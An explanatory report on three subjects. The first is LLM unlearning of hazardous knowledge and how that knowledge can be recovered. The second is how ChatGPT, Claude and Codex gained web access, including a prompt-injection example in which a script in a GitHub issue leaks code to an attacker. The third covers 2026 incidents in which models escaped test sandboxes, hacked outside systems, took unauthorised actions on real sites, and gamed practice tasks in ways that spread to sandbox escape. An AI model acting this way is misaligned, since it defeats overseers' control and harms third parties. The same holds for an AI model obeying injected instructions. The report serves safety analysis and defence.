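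The questions cover knowledge that is close to dangerous knowledge but safe to publish. To check that they were a fair stand-in for the dangerous material, the researchers withheld 122 biology questions they considered too sensitive to release. Models scored about the same on the withheld questions as on the public ones, both before and after unlearning.

The same paper introduced representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU), the method that Rathi and Radford later tried on medicine. RMU scrambles the activity at one layer of the network, usually an early one. Training pushes that layer's activity on forget text towards a large multiple of a fixed random direction, which makes it hard for later layers to process. It also penalises any difference from a frozen copy of the original model on retain text.

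An earlier version of RMU pushed the model's internal activity in a direction meant to make the model respond like a novice. Li and colleagues found that the direction hardly mattered and that the method worked by making the activity much larger. This suggests that RMU stops the model from processing text about the subject without necessarily deleting the facts.

The table gives scores before and after RMU on three open models. The last three columns are subjects within MMLU, the broad knowledge test.

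| Model | Hazardous biology | Hazardous computer security | All of MMLU | College biology | Virology | Ordinary computer security |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 63.7 → 31.2 | 44.0 → 28.2 | 58.1 → 57.1 | 68.1 → 63.2 | 52.4 → 25.9 | 65.0 → 45.0 |
| Yi-34B | 75.3 → 30.7 | 49.7 → 29.0 | 72.6 → 70.6 | 88.9 → 84.0 | 57.2 → 22.3 | 84.0 → 46.0 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 74.8 → 34.0 | 52.0 → 30.8 | 68.2 → 67.1 | 82.6 → 81.3 | 50.0 → 34.3 | 80.0 → 58.0 |

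RMU was clearly better than the older methods in the paper. LLMU, one of those methods, cut Zephyr's MMLU score to 44.7% while lowering its hazardous biology score by only about four points. But most of the damage RMU did is hard to see in the MMLU average. Virology is one of MMLU's 57 subjects, so if each subject counted equally, Zephyr's 26.5-point loss in virology would lower the average by less than half a point.

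Li and colleagues didn't try to remove the model's knowledge of hazardous chemistry, because they were unsure that the benefit would outweigh the harm to its general abilities.

### Why neighbouring subjects suffer

The same pattern appears when the subject is harmless. Li and colleagues made Zephyr forget law while trying to preserve jurisprudence, the theory of law. The jurisprudence score fell by 34.3 points, more than the law score, which fell by 28.9. Forgetting economics lowered the econometrics score by only 4.4 points, and forgetting physics lowered the mathematics score by 5.4.

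*Orthogonal Boundary Unlearning for Dual-Use Concepts in Large Language Models* (Ronchetti, 2026) gives three reasons for this kind of damage. Harmless and dangerous work in a field share a vocabulary. A model's early and middle layers also represent the two in much the same way, and the difference emerges mostly in later layers. Finally, a network stores more concepts than it has separate places for, so a change aimed at one concept alters others. RMU acts on an early layer of Zephyr, where questions about vaccines and weapons are probably represented most alike.

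It is hard to protect neighbouring subjects by choosing better retain text. Li and colleagues collected harmless biology and computing texts for this purpose, but RMU worked better with general Wikipedia articles. Text too close to the forgotten subject risked teaching it back to the model.

*Protecting Sensitive Knowledge Under LLM Unlearning* (2026) reviews studies reporting that unlearning can also damage a model's knowledge of facts that a person could infer from the forgotten ones. *PreUnlearn* (2026) investigates whether a developer could predict, before running the procedure, which knowledge it will damage.

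### Choosing where the forgotten text goes

A model that has unlearned a topic can fail to answer unrelated questions if the prompt mentions that topic. In *RA²*, Ling, Xiao and colleagues (2026) asked versions of Zephyr which pigment makes plants green. The RMU version correctly answered chlorophyll, but replied "This is a saaaa" when the researchers added a preface containing words such as "biosecurity". A hospital safety officer who pasted in a paragraph about a pathogen and then asked an ordinary question could run into the same problem.

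Ling and colleagues criticize methods like RMU for pushing the model's activity away from the dangerous subject without controlling where it ends up. Their method, RA², pulls the activity towards what ordinary text produces. They collect 5,000 varied samples of the model's activity on retain text. For each token of forget text, they train the model to move its activity towards the few closest samples. At the next layer, they train it to process retain text as before.

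They tested the method on Zephyr and the newer Qwen3-8B. For the last column of the table, they put a hazardous question before each MMLU question and scored only the MMLU answer. The figures are averages of ten runs.

| Model | Method | Hazardous biology | MMLU | MMLU after a hazardous question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | None | 63.7% | 58.1% | 55.9% |
| Zephyr-7B | RMU | 28.6% | 56.5% | 29.5% |
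| Zephyr-7B | RA² | 29.8% | 56.6% | 42.2% |
| Qwen3-8B | None | 76.2% | 72.9% | 73.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | RMU | 36.3% | 57.3% | 44.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | RA² | 31.0% | 66.6% | 50.6% |

On Zephyr, the two methods look equal on plain MMLU, but RA² halved the loss on questions that followed a hazardous one. Both methods did more harm to Qwen3-8B, where even RA² lowered the plain MMLU score by 6.3 points. Two models aren't enough to show that more knowledgeable ones lose more, but a one-point loss on Zephyr, a 2023 model, is a poor guide to the loss on newer models. The last column measures only how easily the topic disturbs other answers, so a model with no knowledge of virology could still do well on it.

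Ling and colleagues varied the retain weight in separate runs on Zephyr. Cutting it from 260 to 80 lowered MMLU by 1.3 points, but the score after a hazardous question fell from 43.0% to 29.3%. A developer who watched only MMLU while adjusting the weight would have missed most of the damage. With no retain weight, MMLU fell to 26.8%, close to guessing.

### Balancing several aims at once

Zhong, Liu and Zhu (2026), in *Harmonizing Multi-Objective LLM Unlearning via Unified Domain Representation and Bidirectional Logit Distillation*, directly train the model to keep its knowledge of neighbouring topics. Their method also has to remove the target knowledge, keep general knowledge, and resist an attack in which someone writes the start of the model's answer for it. In early tests on Llama 3.2 3B, a small open model, they found that training for one of these aims barely helped with the others.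 They suspected this was because the training material differed too much between aims, with book chapters for one and questions for another.

They therefore rewrote everything as questions and answers. A frozen copy of the model receives an instruction, such as to refuse questions about a certain book. The model being changed sees only the question and learns to answer as the copy does. Training also lowers its confidence in answers that it favours but the copy does not.

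The main test was to forget the Harry Potter books while keeping knowledge of related topics such as *Fantastic Beasts*. Scores in the table are out of 100, and lower scores are better for the forgotten books and for attacks.

| Method | Forgotten books | General questions | Neighbouring topics | MMLU | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.1 | 84.3 | 57.3 | 60.8 | 70.5 |
| Training on refusals and correct answers | 0.3 | 49.6 | 50.7 | 50.2 | 1.5 |
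| MOLLM, an earlier method | 19.9 | 83.6 | 57.4 | 60.8 | 69.2 |
| Zhong and colleagues' method | 2.7 | 78.1 | 58.5 | 59.2 | 12.5 |

The new method removed most of the target knowledge and preserved the neighbouring topics, but scores on general questions fell by 6.2 points. However, Zhong and colleagues had a language model list the neighbouring topics and then trained on questions about them. The method might be worse at preserving topics missing from that list. This is a bigger concern for virology than for a series of novels, because virology has far more neighbouring topics.

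Xu and colleagues sort the evidence for unlearning into six kinds. Tests of RMU mainly covered efficacy (whether the target is gone) and utility (whether other abilities remain). RA² improves on specificity (whether unrelated information is left intact), and Zhong and colleagues add robustness (whether the removal withstands attempts to recover the target). The remaining two are persistence (whether the target stays gone after later updates) and completeness (whether it is gone from the whole system, including any databases or saved conversations the model can read).

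### When a low cost means little was removed

MOLLM had almost no effect on performance on general questions, neighbouring topics or MMLU, but it also left most of the Harry Potter knowledge in place, and attacks still worked 69% of the time. A small measured loss can therefore be a sign that the unlearning failed.

Ronchetti's results show the connection across four small models. The method records the model's activity on harmless questions that resemble dangerous ones, then allows only changes that preserve the main patterns of that activity. The table shows the version that trains the model further.

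| Model | Hazardous computer security | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 41.1% → 40.6% | 57.1% → 56.3% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 49.3% → 48.0% | 73.9% → 72.9% |
| SmolLM3-3B | 42.7% → 42.1% | 58.0% → 58.2% |
| Granite-4.2-3B | 38.4% → 28.1% | 52.4% → 32.3% |

Three models lost almost no general or hazardous knowledge. Granite lost most of its hazardous knowledge and 20 points on MMLU. A second version of the method, which edits the weights directly, let Ronchetti vary how much of the harmless activity to protect. On Gemma, lowering the protected share from 99% to 90% reduced hazardous knowledge by another five points and the MMLU score by seven.

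The method did change how the models behaved. Qwen3.5-4B's compliance with dangerous requests fell from 22.5% to 3.9%, but it still answered multiple-choice questions correctly almost as often as before, so it had learned to refuse more than it had forgotten. Ronchetti also reports that the models still answered nearly all harmless questions, but that measure doesn't reflect whether the answers were correct. Granite scored 99.8% on it despite its collapse on MMLU.

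*Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026), which also restricts changes to protect other knowledge, found a clear trade-off on two other models. RMU is a partial exception because it brought scores on hazardous knowledge close to chance while lowering MMLU by only one or two points. Li and colleagues also trained a simple classifier to read the answers from the unlearned models' internal activity, and it did barely better than guessing.

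But when Li and colleagues further trained an unlearned model on text about hacking, its score on the hazardous questions recovered. They concluded that RMU doesn't reduce the risk from models that anyone can download. *Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions* (2026) reports that such recovery is common and that much of the information may remain in the weights.

An attacker can sometimes undo unlearning without training the model. *Forgetting That Sticks* (2026) reports that existing methods fail when someone compresses the model to four bits per number, a routine way to save memory. But RA² scored 29.3% on hazardous biology before such compression and 29.0% after it, so not every method fails this way.

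A reported loss of knowledge is hard to interpret unless the researchers also tested whether the knowledge can be recovered. If it can, a determined attacker with a copy of the model can still recover most of the virology knowledge that ordinary users have lost.

### One word for several aims

Researchers also disagree about what unlearning is supposed to achieve. The term dates from 2015, and most early work dealt with people's legal right to have their data deleted. In that case, the ideal result is the model that the developer would have had without certain documents:

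unlearned model ≈ model trained on everything except those documents

Removing a dangerous subject is a different goal, because the developer can supply only some examples of it:

unlearned model ≈ model trained on everything except all text about the subject

Two papers distinguish deleting specified documents from suppressing a capability, but they disagree about which goal to call "unlearning". Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues (2026), in *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining*, call the first "untraining" and the second "unlearning". Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, reserve "machine unlearning" for the first and describe WMDP as a test of capability suppression.

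What counts as a cost depends on the goal of unlearning. Suppose a developer has to delete one news article about an election. Other articles report the same result, so a model trained without that article would still be able to identify the winner. If the unlearned model can't, the method has removed too much. Yoon and colleagues give an opposite example, in which a company trains a model on mathematical solutions copied from a rival without permission, and the model becomes better at mathematics in general. If the company has to delete the solutions, the model should lose that improvement too. A benchmark that rewards high mathematics scores would wrongly count this loss as damage.

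| Aim | Suitable test |
|---|---|
| Delete certain documents | Compare with a model trained without them |
| Remove a dangerous subject | Hazardous questions, neighbouring subjects and attempts at recovery |
| Stop the model disclosing something | Ask for it in many different ways |
| Correct a fact | Check for the new answer and for traces of the old one |

Yoon and colleagues accept that nobody can afford to retrain a leading model just for comparison, and that a company that only wants to keep its product from revealing something may be satisfied if the model doesn't answer. They still want researchers to say which goal they claim to have met and to use the best available substitute for a retrained model, such as a smaller one.

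Such a comparison is also the best way to measure lost capability, because it separates the loss that any removal would cause from the damage done by the method. MUSE, the benchmark that supplied Zhong and colleagues' Harry Potter test, includes a model trained without the books. It scored 69.1% on the knowledge that was meant to stay, slightly more than the 66.9% of the model trained with them. In Ling and colleagues' tests, the model scored 55.4% after unlearning with RA² and 53.2% after RMU. Training without the books did not reduce the other knowledge, so the unlearning methods themselves caused the loss of more than ten points.

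### Unlearning or filtering

Unlearning takes a tiny fraction of the compute needed to train a model from scratch, even including the runs needed to choose the weights. In Ling and colleagues' tests, RMU took about a minute and a half to train on Zephyr, and RA² took about five minutes. Choosing the weights takes longer because a developer has to repeat the run with different settings and test each result.

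This saving matters most to a developer who finds a problem after training. A developer who is about to train a model anyway can filter the training text cheaply, and in *Deep Ignorance* filtering withstood further training much better than methods applied after the original training. Filtering is therefore the better choice for a model that anyone will be able to download, if the developer decides before training it.

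The case for unlearning is stronger when the model stays on a company's own servers. Li and colleagues suggest that the company apply it after any training by customers and just before making the model available, so that nobody outside can train the knowledge back in. The company can give approved users the original model, so it doesn't have to pay for a second training run. Everyone else, such as a student revising for a virology exam, would get the damaged version.

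## How products gained access to the web

ChatGPT, Claude and OpenAI's coding agent Codex all launched without access to the live web and gained it later. OpenAI let Codex users switch on a network connection 18 days after launch. Anthropic took much longer, adding web search to Claude in March 2025, almost two years after ChatGPT first got a browser. The competition argument predicts this pattern, but better safeguards, cheaper search and more capable models could also have produced it. These causes are hard to tell apart, partly because neither company's announcements gave a figure for how much less useful the products were without the web.

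### ChatGPT's first browser

When OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022, the chatbot could draw only on its training data, which ended in September 2021. That was still the default in March 2023, when the company announced plugins, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI debuts new plugin feature for ChatGPT* (2023). OpenAI already knew how to connect a model to the web, because it had built WebGPT, a research model that could browse.

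Plugins connected ChatGPT to outside services, such as the travel site Expedia, and OpenAI made two of its own, a web browser and a tool for running code. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT plugins* (2023), the company introduced plugins because users had been asking for them since ChatGPT's launch and because training data could be out of date. Testers had found that plugins without safeguards could help someone send fraudulent emails or get around the model's safety restrictions. OpenAI therefore let the browser fetch pages but not fill in forms, kept it separate from the company's other systems, and released plugins to a small group of users first.

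OpenAI kept the code tool offline. A program with a network connection can send any file it can read to any address, so the risk was greater than with a browser that only fetched pages. OpenAI acknowledged that this limited what the tool could do but called it "the right initial tradeoff". The company didn't say how many tasks the tool failed as a result.

The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit research group, presented plugins in its *AI Safety Newsletter #1* as a case of competition taking priority over safety. About a week after OpenAI announced them, Anthropic gave its own model access to Zapier, a service that can take actions in more than 5,000 apps. The Center considered it likely that OpenAI's decision had put pressure on Anthropic. But Zapier was also one of the first companies to make a ChatGPT plugin, so it may have been offering its service to several AI developers at once. A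 week is also very little time to plan and build such a connection.

### Withdrawal and return

According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes*, the company offered browsing as a test feature to all subscribers to ChatGPT Plus, the paid version, from 12 May 2023 and switched it off on 3 July. It did so because the model sometimes reproduced the full text of a page when a user asked for it. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Pauses ChatGPT's 'Browse With Bing' as Users Bypass Paywalls* (2023) reported that people had been using browsing to read articles behind paywalls, and that OpenAI said it wanted to "do right by content owners".

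Browsing returned on 27 September, after 86 days, and left its test phase on 17 October. Fortune (2023) reported that OpenAI announced the return on LinkedIn and X without a blog post. OpenAI's stated reason was that users could now get current information with links to sources. The Decoder reported that the new version was better at following websites' instructions to crawlers and could no longer open the latest *New York Times* articles. It is unclear how much of this was new, because OpenAI had already said in March that the browser obeyed robots.txt files.

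This episode fits the decision rule for keeping a restriction better than it fits a simple race. Publishers could sue OpenAI over copied articles, so much of the harm would have fallen on the company, and it gave up a popular feature for 12 weeks to avoid that. When browsing came back, some of the web stayed closed. Users permanently lost access to each day's *New York Times* through the feature, in exchange for a safeguard that protected the newspaper and OpenAI.

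### Claude's web search

Anthropic introduced web search on 20 March 2025 for paying users in the United States, who had to switch it on. Anthropic's *Claude can now search the web* (2025) gives recent information and better accuracy as the reasons for adding it. Claude's answers would link to their sources so that users could check them. On 27 May, the company extended search to every plan worldwide, including the free one. Anthropic said that search improved accuracy on tasks that benefit from recent data, but did not say by how much.

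Anthropic's rivals already had web search when Claude gained it. Engadget's *Anthropic's Claude chatbot can now search the web too* described Anthropic as catching up, noting that OpenAI had begun giving subscribers ChatGPT Search, a newer version of its web search, the previous autumn. VentureBeat called search one of the features that Claude's users had requested most. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about language models, called it "sorely needed" in *Claude can now search the web* (Willison, 2025). For him, the lack of search had been one of the big remaining reasons to keep using other companies' models. The competition argument depends on users choosing models this way, though Willison is a single, unusually well-informed user.

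Anthropic's announcement didn't describe Claude's earlier lack of search as a safety measure. If the company just hadn't finished building the feature, Claude is a poor example of a developer giving up a restriction. The delay also counts against the strongest version of the competition argument, since Anthropic stayed in business for two years with a chatbot that couldn't search the web.

At first, search worked only with Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The Decoder suggested that Anthropic had chosen a reasoning model for better accuracy. If so, Anthropic may have been waiting for a model that could search well. But a reasoning model can't have been essential, because within seven weeks the company was also offering search to software developers on two older models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the smaller 3.5 Haiku.

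### Codex goes online

Codex's first cloud version is a clearer case, because OpenAI described its lack of internet access as a security measure. According to OpenAI's *Introducing Codex* (16 May 2025), the agent worked in an isolated container with only the customer's code and preinstalled software, and could not reach any website or outside service. The announcement included test scores for fixing bugs, but did not compare the agent with one that had internet access.

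On 3 June, OpenAI let customers switch on internet access for Codex, which it said could now "install dependencies, upgrade packages, run tests that need external resources" (quoted in TechRepublic's *OpenAI Codex Agent Codes, Fixes Bugs, and Writes Tests for 'Legitimate Tasks'*). Developers had been asking for this, according to McKay's *OpenAI's Codex Gets a Major Upgrade*. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, warned of "complex tradeoffs" and told people to read about the risks carefully, in a post quoted in Willison's *Codex agent internet access* (2025).

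Codex's eighteen days offline may have been a planned first stage, rather than a restriction OpenAI lifted because customers asked for web access after the launch. The new option came with a list of approved sites and limits on the kinds of request the agent could send, and OpenAI had probably begun work on these before the launch. It had also released Codex as a research preview, a label companies use for products they expect to change.

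By September 2025, the version of Codex that runs on a programmer's own computer included a web search tool. In January 2026, OpenAI turned search on by default for this version, but limited it to stored copies of pages unless the user asked for live ones.

### Codex's network settings

OpenAI's documentation from mid-2026 describes network access and web search as separate permissions. The first determines what the agent's programs can reach, while the second only returns results for the model to read. The table gives the defaults.

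| Permission | Default | Other choices |
|---|---|---|
| Network during set-up in the cloud | On | |
| Network while the agent works in the cloud | Off | Approved sites only, or any site |
| Network for commands on the user's own computer | Off, but the agent can ask for approval | On, with or without rules about which sites |
| Web search on the user's own computer | Stored pages | Live pages, or no search |

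A Codex cloud task begins with a script that has full internet access, can use passwords and access keys, and installs what the project needs. Codex then removes those secrets, cuts the connection and hands control to the agent, as OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* explains. Most of the packages the project needs are therefore installed before the agent starts. If the agent later finds that it needs another, it can't install it unless the customer has allowed a connection.

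OpenAI's *Agent internet access* gives an example of the danger. A customer asks Codex to fix a problem described on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. The description contains a script that looks like part of the bug report. When Codex runs the script, it sends information about the customer's latest code change to an attacker's website.

The script would fail if the network were off, or if the customer had allowed only certain sites and the attacker's wasn't among them. A third setting, which limits the agent to requests that fetch information, would also block the script because the script posts data. That setting isn't enough alone, since an attacker can hide stolen text in the address of a page that the agent fetches.

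Choosing the sites takes trial and error, so OpenAI supplies a preset list of common sources of software. The list had 71 entries when Willison described it in June 2025 and still had 71 in mid-2026. Willison thought the approach was sensible but pointed out that any of those sites might offer a way to leak data. The list includes github.com, where anyone can publish a page with hidden instructions. A shorter list would be safer but would block more installations, and OpenAI has not published how many tasks fail under each choice.

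Searching stored pages instead of live ones reduces the agent's exposure to hidden instructions, though OpenAI still tells users not to trust the results. If a programmer turns off the sandbox, search defaults to live pages. OpenAI labels running without the sandbox dangerous and advises against it.

### How OpenAI restricts its own staff

OpenAI sets tighter rules for its employees' use of Codex than it requires customers to follow. *Running Codex safely at OpenAI* (OpenAI, 2026) gives examples of the settings, which administrators can enforce so that individual staff can't override them. Web search uses only stored pages. Codex can connect freely to expected sites, such as OpenAI's own, but is blocked from some others, such as Pastebin, where anyone can post text. It needs approval to connect to an unfamiliar site.

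Waiting for a person to approve every request would slow the work, so a second AI agent reviews many of them. It sees the planned action and the recent context, and it can approve low-risk actions, as well as riskier ones that the user has clearly authorised. Any action it doesn't approve waits for a person's decision. This reduces the delay that Gwern expected would make people abandon supervision, but it hands part of the supervision to another model.

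These rules are better evidence of how OpenAI values a restriction than a product announcement would be. The company benefits directly when its programmers work faster, and it knows Codex's abilities well. It still judged that the loss from relying on stored pages and limited connections was smaller than the risk to its code and secrets. Its staff may lose less than other users would, because a large company can keep many of the tools and documents they need on its own network.

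OpenAI also logs how often the network rules block Codex or make it ask for approval, and uses the logs to adjust the settings. It hasn't published the counts, which would give outsiders at least a rough idea of how often the restrictions interfere with real work.

### Products that stay restricted

OpenAI added Lockdown Mode to ChatGPT in February 2026, after spending three years connecting the product to more of the web. At first it offered the mode only to organisations, with executives and security teams in mind, and said that most users didn't need it. In June it extended the mode to personal accounts, for people OpenAI describes as willing to "trade elements of product functionality for stricter product guardrails". As ChatGPT has grown, users in Lockdown Mode have also had to go without some newer features, such as the one that connects ChatGPT to their bank accounts.

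Lockdown Mode shows that some customers will accept a less useful product, but it doesn't show that a restriction on everyone would last. The mode is optional, so OpenAI doesn't lose the customers who would dislike it. It also doesn't cover everything the company sells. OpenAI notes, for example, that it has no effect on Codex's network access. Meanwhile, the main product has continued to gain access. In September 2026, the company introduced "dots", agents that work continuously on their own cloud computers and use the customer's connected apps.

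Some government agencies and companies run models on networks with no internet connection. In 2024, for example, Microsoft set up a version of GPT-4 for US intelligence agencies on such a network. A company can do much the same by running a downloadable model, such as OpenAI's gpt-oss, on its own machines. The owner of a disconnected model has to bring in every update by hand.

An agency that may not connect secret files to the internet accepts a model without web access because the alternative is no model at all. It can recover part of the loss by letting the model search the agency's own documents, which may be more useful to an intelligence analyst than the web. In 2023, OpenAI released free code for this kind of search that an organisation could run itself. OpenAI considered the main risks to be privacy and people seeing files they had no right to see.

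### Separating the possible causes

Companies rarely admit in an announcement that they are losing customers, so their stated reasons don't show whether commercial pressure played a part. The dates don't show this either, because the possible causes affect one another.

The BrowseComp results showed that a browser adds little to a model that can't use it well, so lacking web access was probably much less of a disadvantage for a chatbot in 2023 than in 2025. As models became better at searching, users had more reason to leave a product that couldn't search, which would have increased competitive pressure. If so, the models' greater ability and competition both contributed to products gaining web access.

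It is also hard to tell whether better safeguards led OpenAI to expand access. The company usually added some new protection when it did so, such as a browser that couldn't fill in forms, a list of approved sites or a store of saved pages. It may have waited until the risk was acceptable, or it may have already decided to expand access for commercial reasons and then built whatever protection it could in time. OpenAI has said that it will remove the "Elevated Risk" labels from ChatGPT and Codex features once security has improved enough. If it publishes the test results behind such a decision, outsiders could check whether the improvement came first.

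Search also costs money to provide. In May 2025, Anthropic charged software developers $10 per 1,000 searches, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic adds web search to Claude API for real-time data and research*. At that price, 600 searches a month would cost $6, a large part of a $20 subscription. Anthropic's own costs were presumably lower, but free users pay no subscription to cover them. Both companies gave search to paying customers first, which is consistent with either concern about cost or a cautious test on a smaller group.

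Records inside the companies could separate these explanations.

| Possible cause | What the records would show |
|---|---|
| Competition | More cancellations among users without search, especially after a rival's launch |
| Better safeguards | A launch that waited until attacks in testing fell below a set rate |
| Cheaper search | A launch soon after the cost per search fell |
| More capable models | Little benefit from search with the old model and a large benefit with the new one |

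A company could best measure how many customers it loses by withholding search if it gave search to users at random. Comparing people who switched it on with people who didn't would be misleading, because the first group probably needed it more. In an invented example, a company has a million subscribers paying $20 a month, and in one month 4% of those with search cancel, compared with 5% of those without it. Withholding search from everyone would then lose the company an extra 10,000 subscribers that month, reducing its monthly income by $200,000. That reduction would grow by about the same amount each further month.

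If each subscriber made 30 searches a month at one cent each, search would cost the company $300,000 a month. The lost income would exceed that in the second month. At 10 cents a search, the cost would be $3 million a month, and the lost income would take 15 months to reach that amount. A company facing the same competitive pressure could therefore add search at once or wait more than a year, depending on the price.

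Even a good experiment would show only how much access helped, not why managers granted it. To learn their reasons, a historian would need dated plans. If OpenAI had scheduled Codex's internet option before releasing the offline version on 16 May 2025, complaints about that version can't explain the decision. If Anthropic moved the launch of Claude's search forward after OpenAI released its own, competition can probably explain the change.

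Some of the data almost certainly exists. The code for the version of Codex that runs on programmers' own computers is public. The January 2026 change that made stored-page search the default links to an experiment on a service that companies use to test product changes, but the results are not public.

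## What happened when laboratories cut live internet access in 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic cut some of their models off from the live internet in October 2026, after models in testing or training had repeatedly reached other organisations' computer systems. Anthropic did this for internal evaluations, and OpenAI for training its most advanced models, which now practise on stored web pages. The companies have published some figures for the time, computing and staff their wider security work took, but their August accounts gave no figures for any ability the models lost. OpenAI's ban was still in force on 18 November, 26 days after the company announced it, but that is too soon to tell whether competition will lead OpenAI to lift it.

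Customers' models stayed online. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* explains that research is different because a model in development may not have finished its safety training.

### The first pauses

Fortune (2026) reported that in July, OpenAI's models escaped from a test environment and hacked the company Hugging Face. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company immediately stopped running its leading models on its research computers wherever the models could run code or use tools that might reach the internet. It soon restored a more limited way to run code, then checked each type of work separately before letting it resume.

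OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. In this stage of training, a model attempts many tasks and the developer strengthens whatever behaviour scored well, so the model gets most of its practice at searching and using tools here. When OpenAI published its account on 18 August, its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold.

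The slowdown had another cause besides the hack. In early August, OpenAI told Axios that it could not rule out "critical" hacking ability in its unreleased model Astra (*OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, 2026). Under its safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI had to slow Astra's development until it had the right safeguards. It then required its strictest isolation for all work on Astra or on cybersecurity, and much of that work stopped until staff could move it to more secure systems. Safety and alignment research moved first, so research on making the models more capable probably waited longest.

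Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that Claude models gained access to outside systems in four cybersecurity tests that should have been offline. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, separately reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions in 9 of 43 test runs. The institute had deliberately allowed internet access in those runs, as it normally did then. It has since stopped doing so by default, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

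Anthropic paused outside cybersecurity tests of unreleased models and briefly paused its own tests. It also stopped some of the riskier reinforcement learning for several weeks. By 31 August, when it published *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the tests were running again and most of the training had resumed. Some high-risk practice tasks were still awaiting human review, and others were awaiting a better detector of escape attempts.

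When the tests resumed, a new default required cybersecurity tests to run without internet access, apart from a connection to the model itself. Anthropic accepted that some tests might need more access. For unreleased models, it would work with the testers to find out whether they could reliably detect and stop a run in which the model exceeded its permitted actions.

### The October restrictions

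Kitson (2026) reports in *OpenAI disables live Internet access during training of advanced AI models* that a model OpenAI was training reached the internet on 20 September through a configuration error. OpenAI suspended its main training work. The Chinese technology writer 程 (2026) says in *OpenAI开始断网训练最强模型* that the halt lasted 11 days, which would have ended it on 1 October, while Kitson says it lasted almost two weeks.

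During the halt, OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which argues that a developer should need structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally, these would be as thorough as the safety cases in other high-risk industries, where a company sets out evidence that an operation is safe. OpenAI called this an aspiration. If it became a rule, training would stop by default until somebody had made the case for continuing, and preparing that case would further delay every run.

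Next, on 9 October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) reported that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, some of them belonging to US government agencies. Southern (2026) reported in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* that Anthropic also cut live web access for its internal evaluations.

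Anthropic considered these actions much less severe than the summer's incidents and their real-world effect minimal. Yet it responded by restricting access more widely than in August, when the new default covered only cybersecurity tests. It may have lost confidence that it could predict which tests were risky, or it may have found that a wide ban would do little harm because most ordinary tests work almost as well without a live connection.

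On 23 October, OpenAI announced that it would train its frontier models without live internet access. By then it had resumed reinforcement learning and internal use of its most advanced models under tighter controls, according to KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*. Kitson reports that the restriction will stay in place until OpenAI develops stronger security.

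OpenAI had not relaxed the restriction by 18 November, when it published *Managing frontier AI risk*. The Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 summarised the rules in force at that time in *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). Models were trained without an internet connection, and the work stopped automatically if a monitor detected that a model had got online. OpenAI could also halt a research model's output within 35 seconds of giving the order.

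### Practising on a stored web

OpenAI copied and indexed a large number of pages in advance, and its models search and browse that collection. It could have closed the network and dropped every task that involved the web, but 程 explains that a leading model needs practice at finding information, operating websites and using software. Without these tasks, its training would no longer resemble its later work.

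Stored pages probably work better in training than in a product. A company can't predict what its customers will ask, but it chooses the training tasks, so it can check that the collection holds the pages each task requires. This is close to the favourable set-up of BrowseComp-Plus. Stored pages also stay the same between attempts, which makes it easier to tell whether a model has improved.

Tasks that change something on a site, such as booking a flight, need more than saved copies. The Ukrainian journalist Сизов (2026) reports in *OpenAI заявляє, що більше не навчатиме свої моделі штучного інтелекту* that OpenAI also uses simulated versions of the internet. A simulated airline site can accept a booking, but somebody has to build it, and it will probably have fewer errors, delays and odd page designs than a real one.

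A gap in the collection can waste an attempt or, worse, teach the model to make up answers. Anthropic has found that practice tasks a model can solve only by cheating contribute disproportionately to bad behaviour. A research question becomes such a task when its only source is missing from the stored web. The model can't answer it honestly, and if a grader rewards a plausible invention, training makes the model more likely to invent answers again.

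Anthropic tested how far such habits can spread by training a model on 80 real practice environments that models had exploited, or could exploit, to earn high scores without doing the work. In simulations, the resulting model tended to break out of its sandbox and attack other systems. The publicly available Claude models did not misbehave as much in the same simulations. The experiment covered exploitable tasks in general, not offline tasks specifically, but it suggests that a developer who moves training offline should recheck every task. Anthropic gives its testers similar advice, because an agent whose target is offline will often look for another way to finish and may go beyond what the test allows.

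A model that has practised only on copied and simulated sites might also be quicker to assume that a real site is another copy. In Anthropic's four cybersecurity incidents, the models had been told that they were in a simulation, and they may have interpreted signs of a real connection as consistent with that. Nobody has shown that practising on copies has this effect, but a developer could test for it before release.

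### Making an offline rule hold

An offline rule could have kept models away from live sites in the British tests and in the evaluations that Anthropic reported in October, because the testers had deliberately allowed web access. In the other cases, the models should already have been offline. OpenAI's July models escaped from a sealed environment, and Anthropic's four cybersecurity tests had an unintended connection. Much of the effort an offline rule requires therefore goes into making sure it works.

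Anthropic admitted that it had largely relied on a single layer of protection, the set-up of the test environment. It has since built a classifier that monitors for a model trying to escape or unexpectedly getting online. The classifier blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. OpenAI's August controls also avoid relying on a single layer, so that one compromised program can't by itself give a model internet access.

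Both companies also use their own models to look for weaknesses. Before OpenAI announced the October restriction, it had its strongest models try to get around the barriers, using hundreds of billions of tokens. Some succeeded. OpenAI then wrote security fixes for several open-source projects, including the core of Linux, which also benefit other organisations that use this software.

According to Kitson, OpenAI says that its monitors currently catch every attempt to get past the barriers, but that stronger models may find weaknesses nobody knows about yet. If so, the work of keeping models offline will have to continue as long as models improve.

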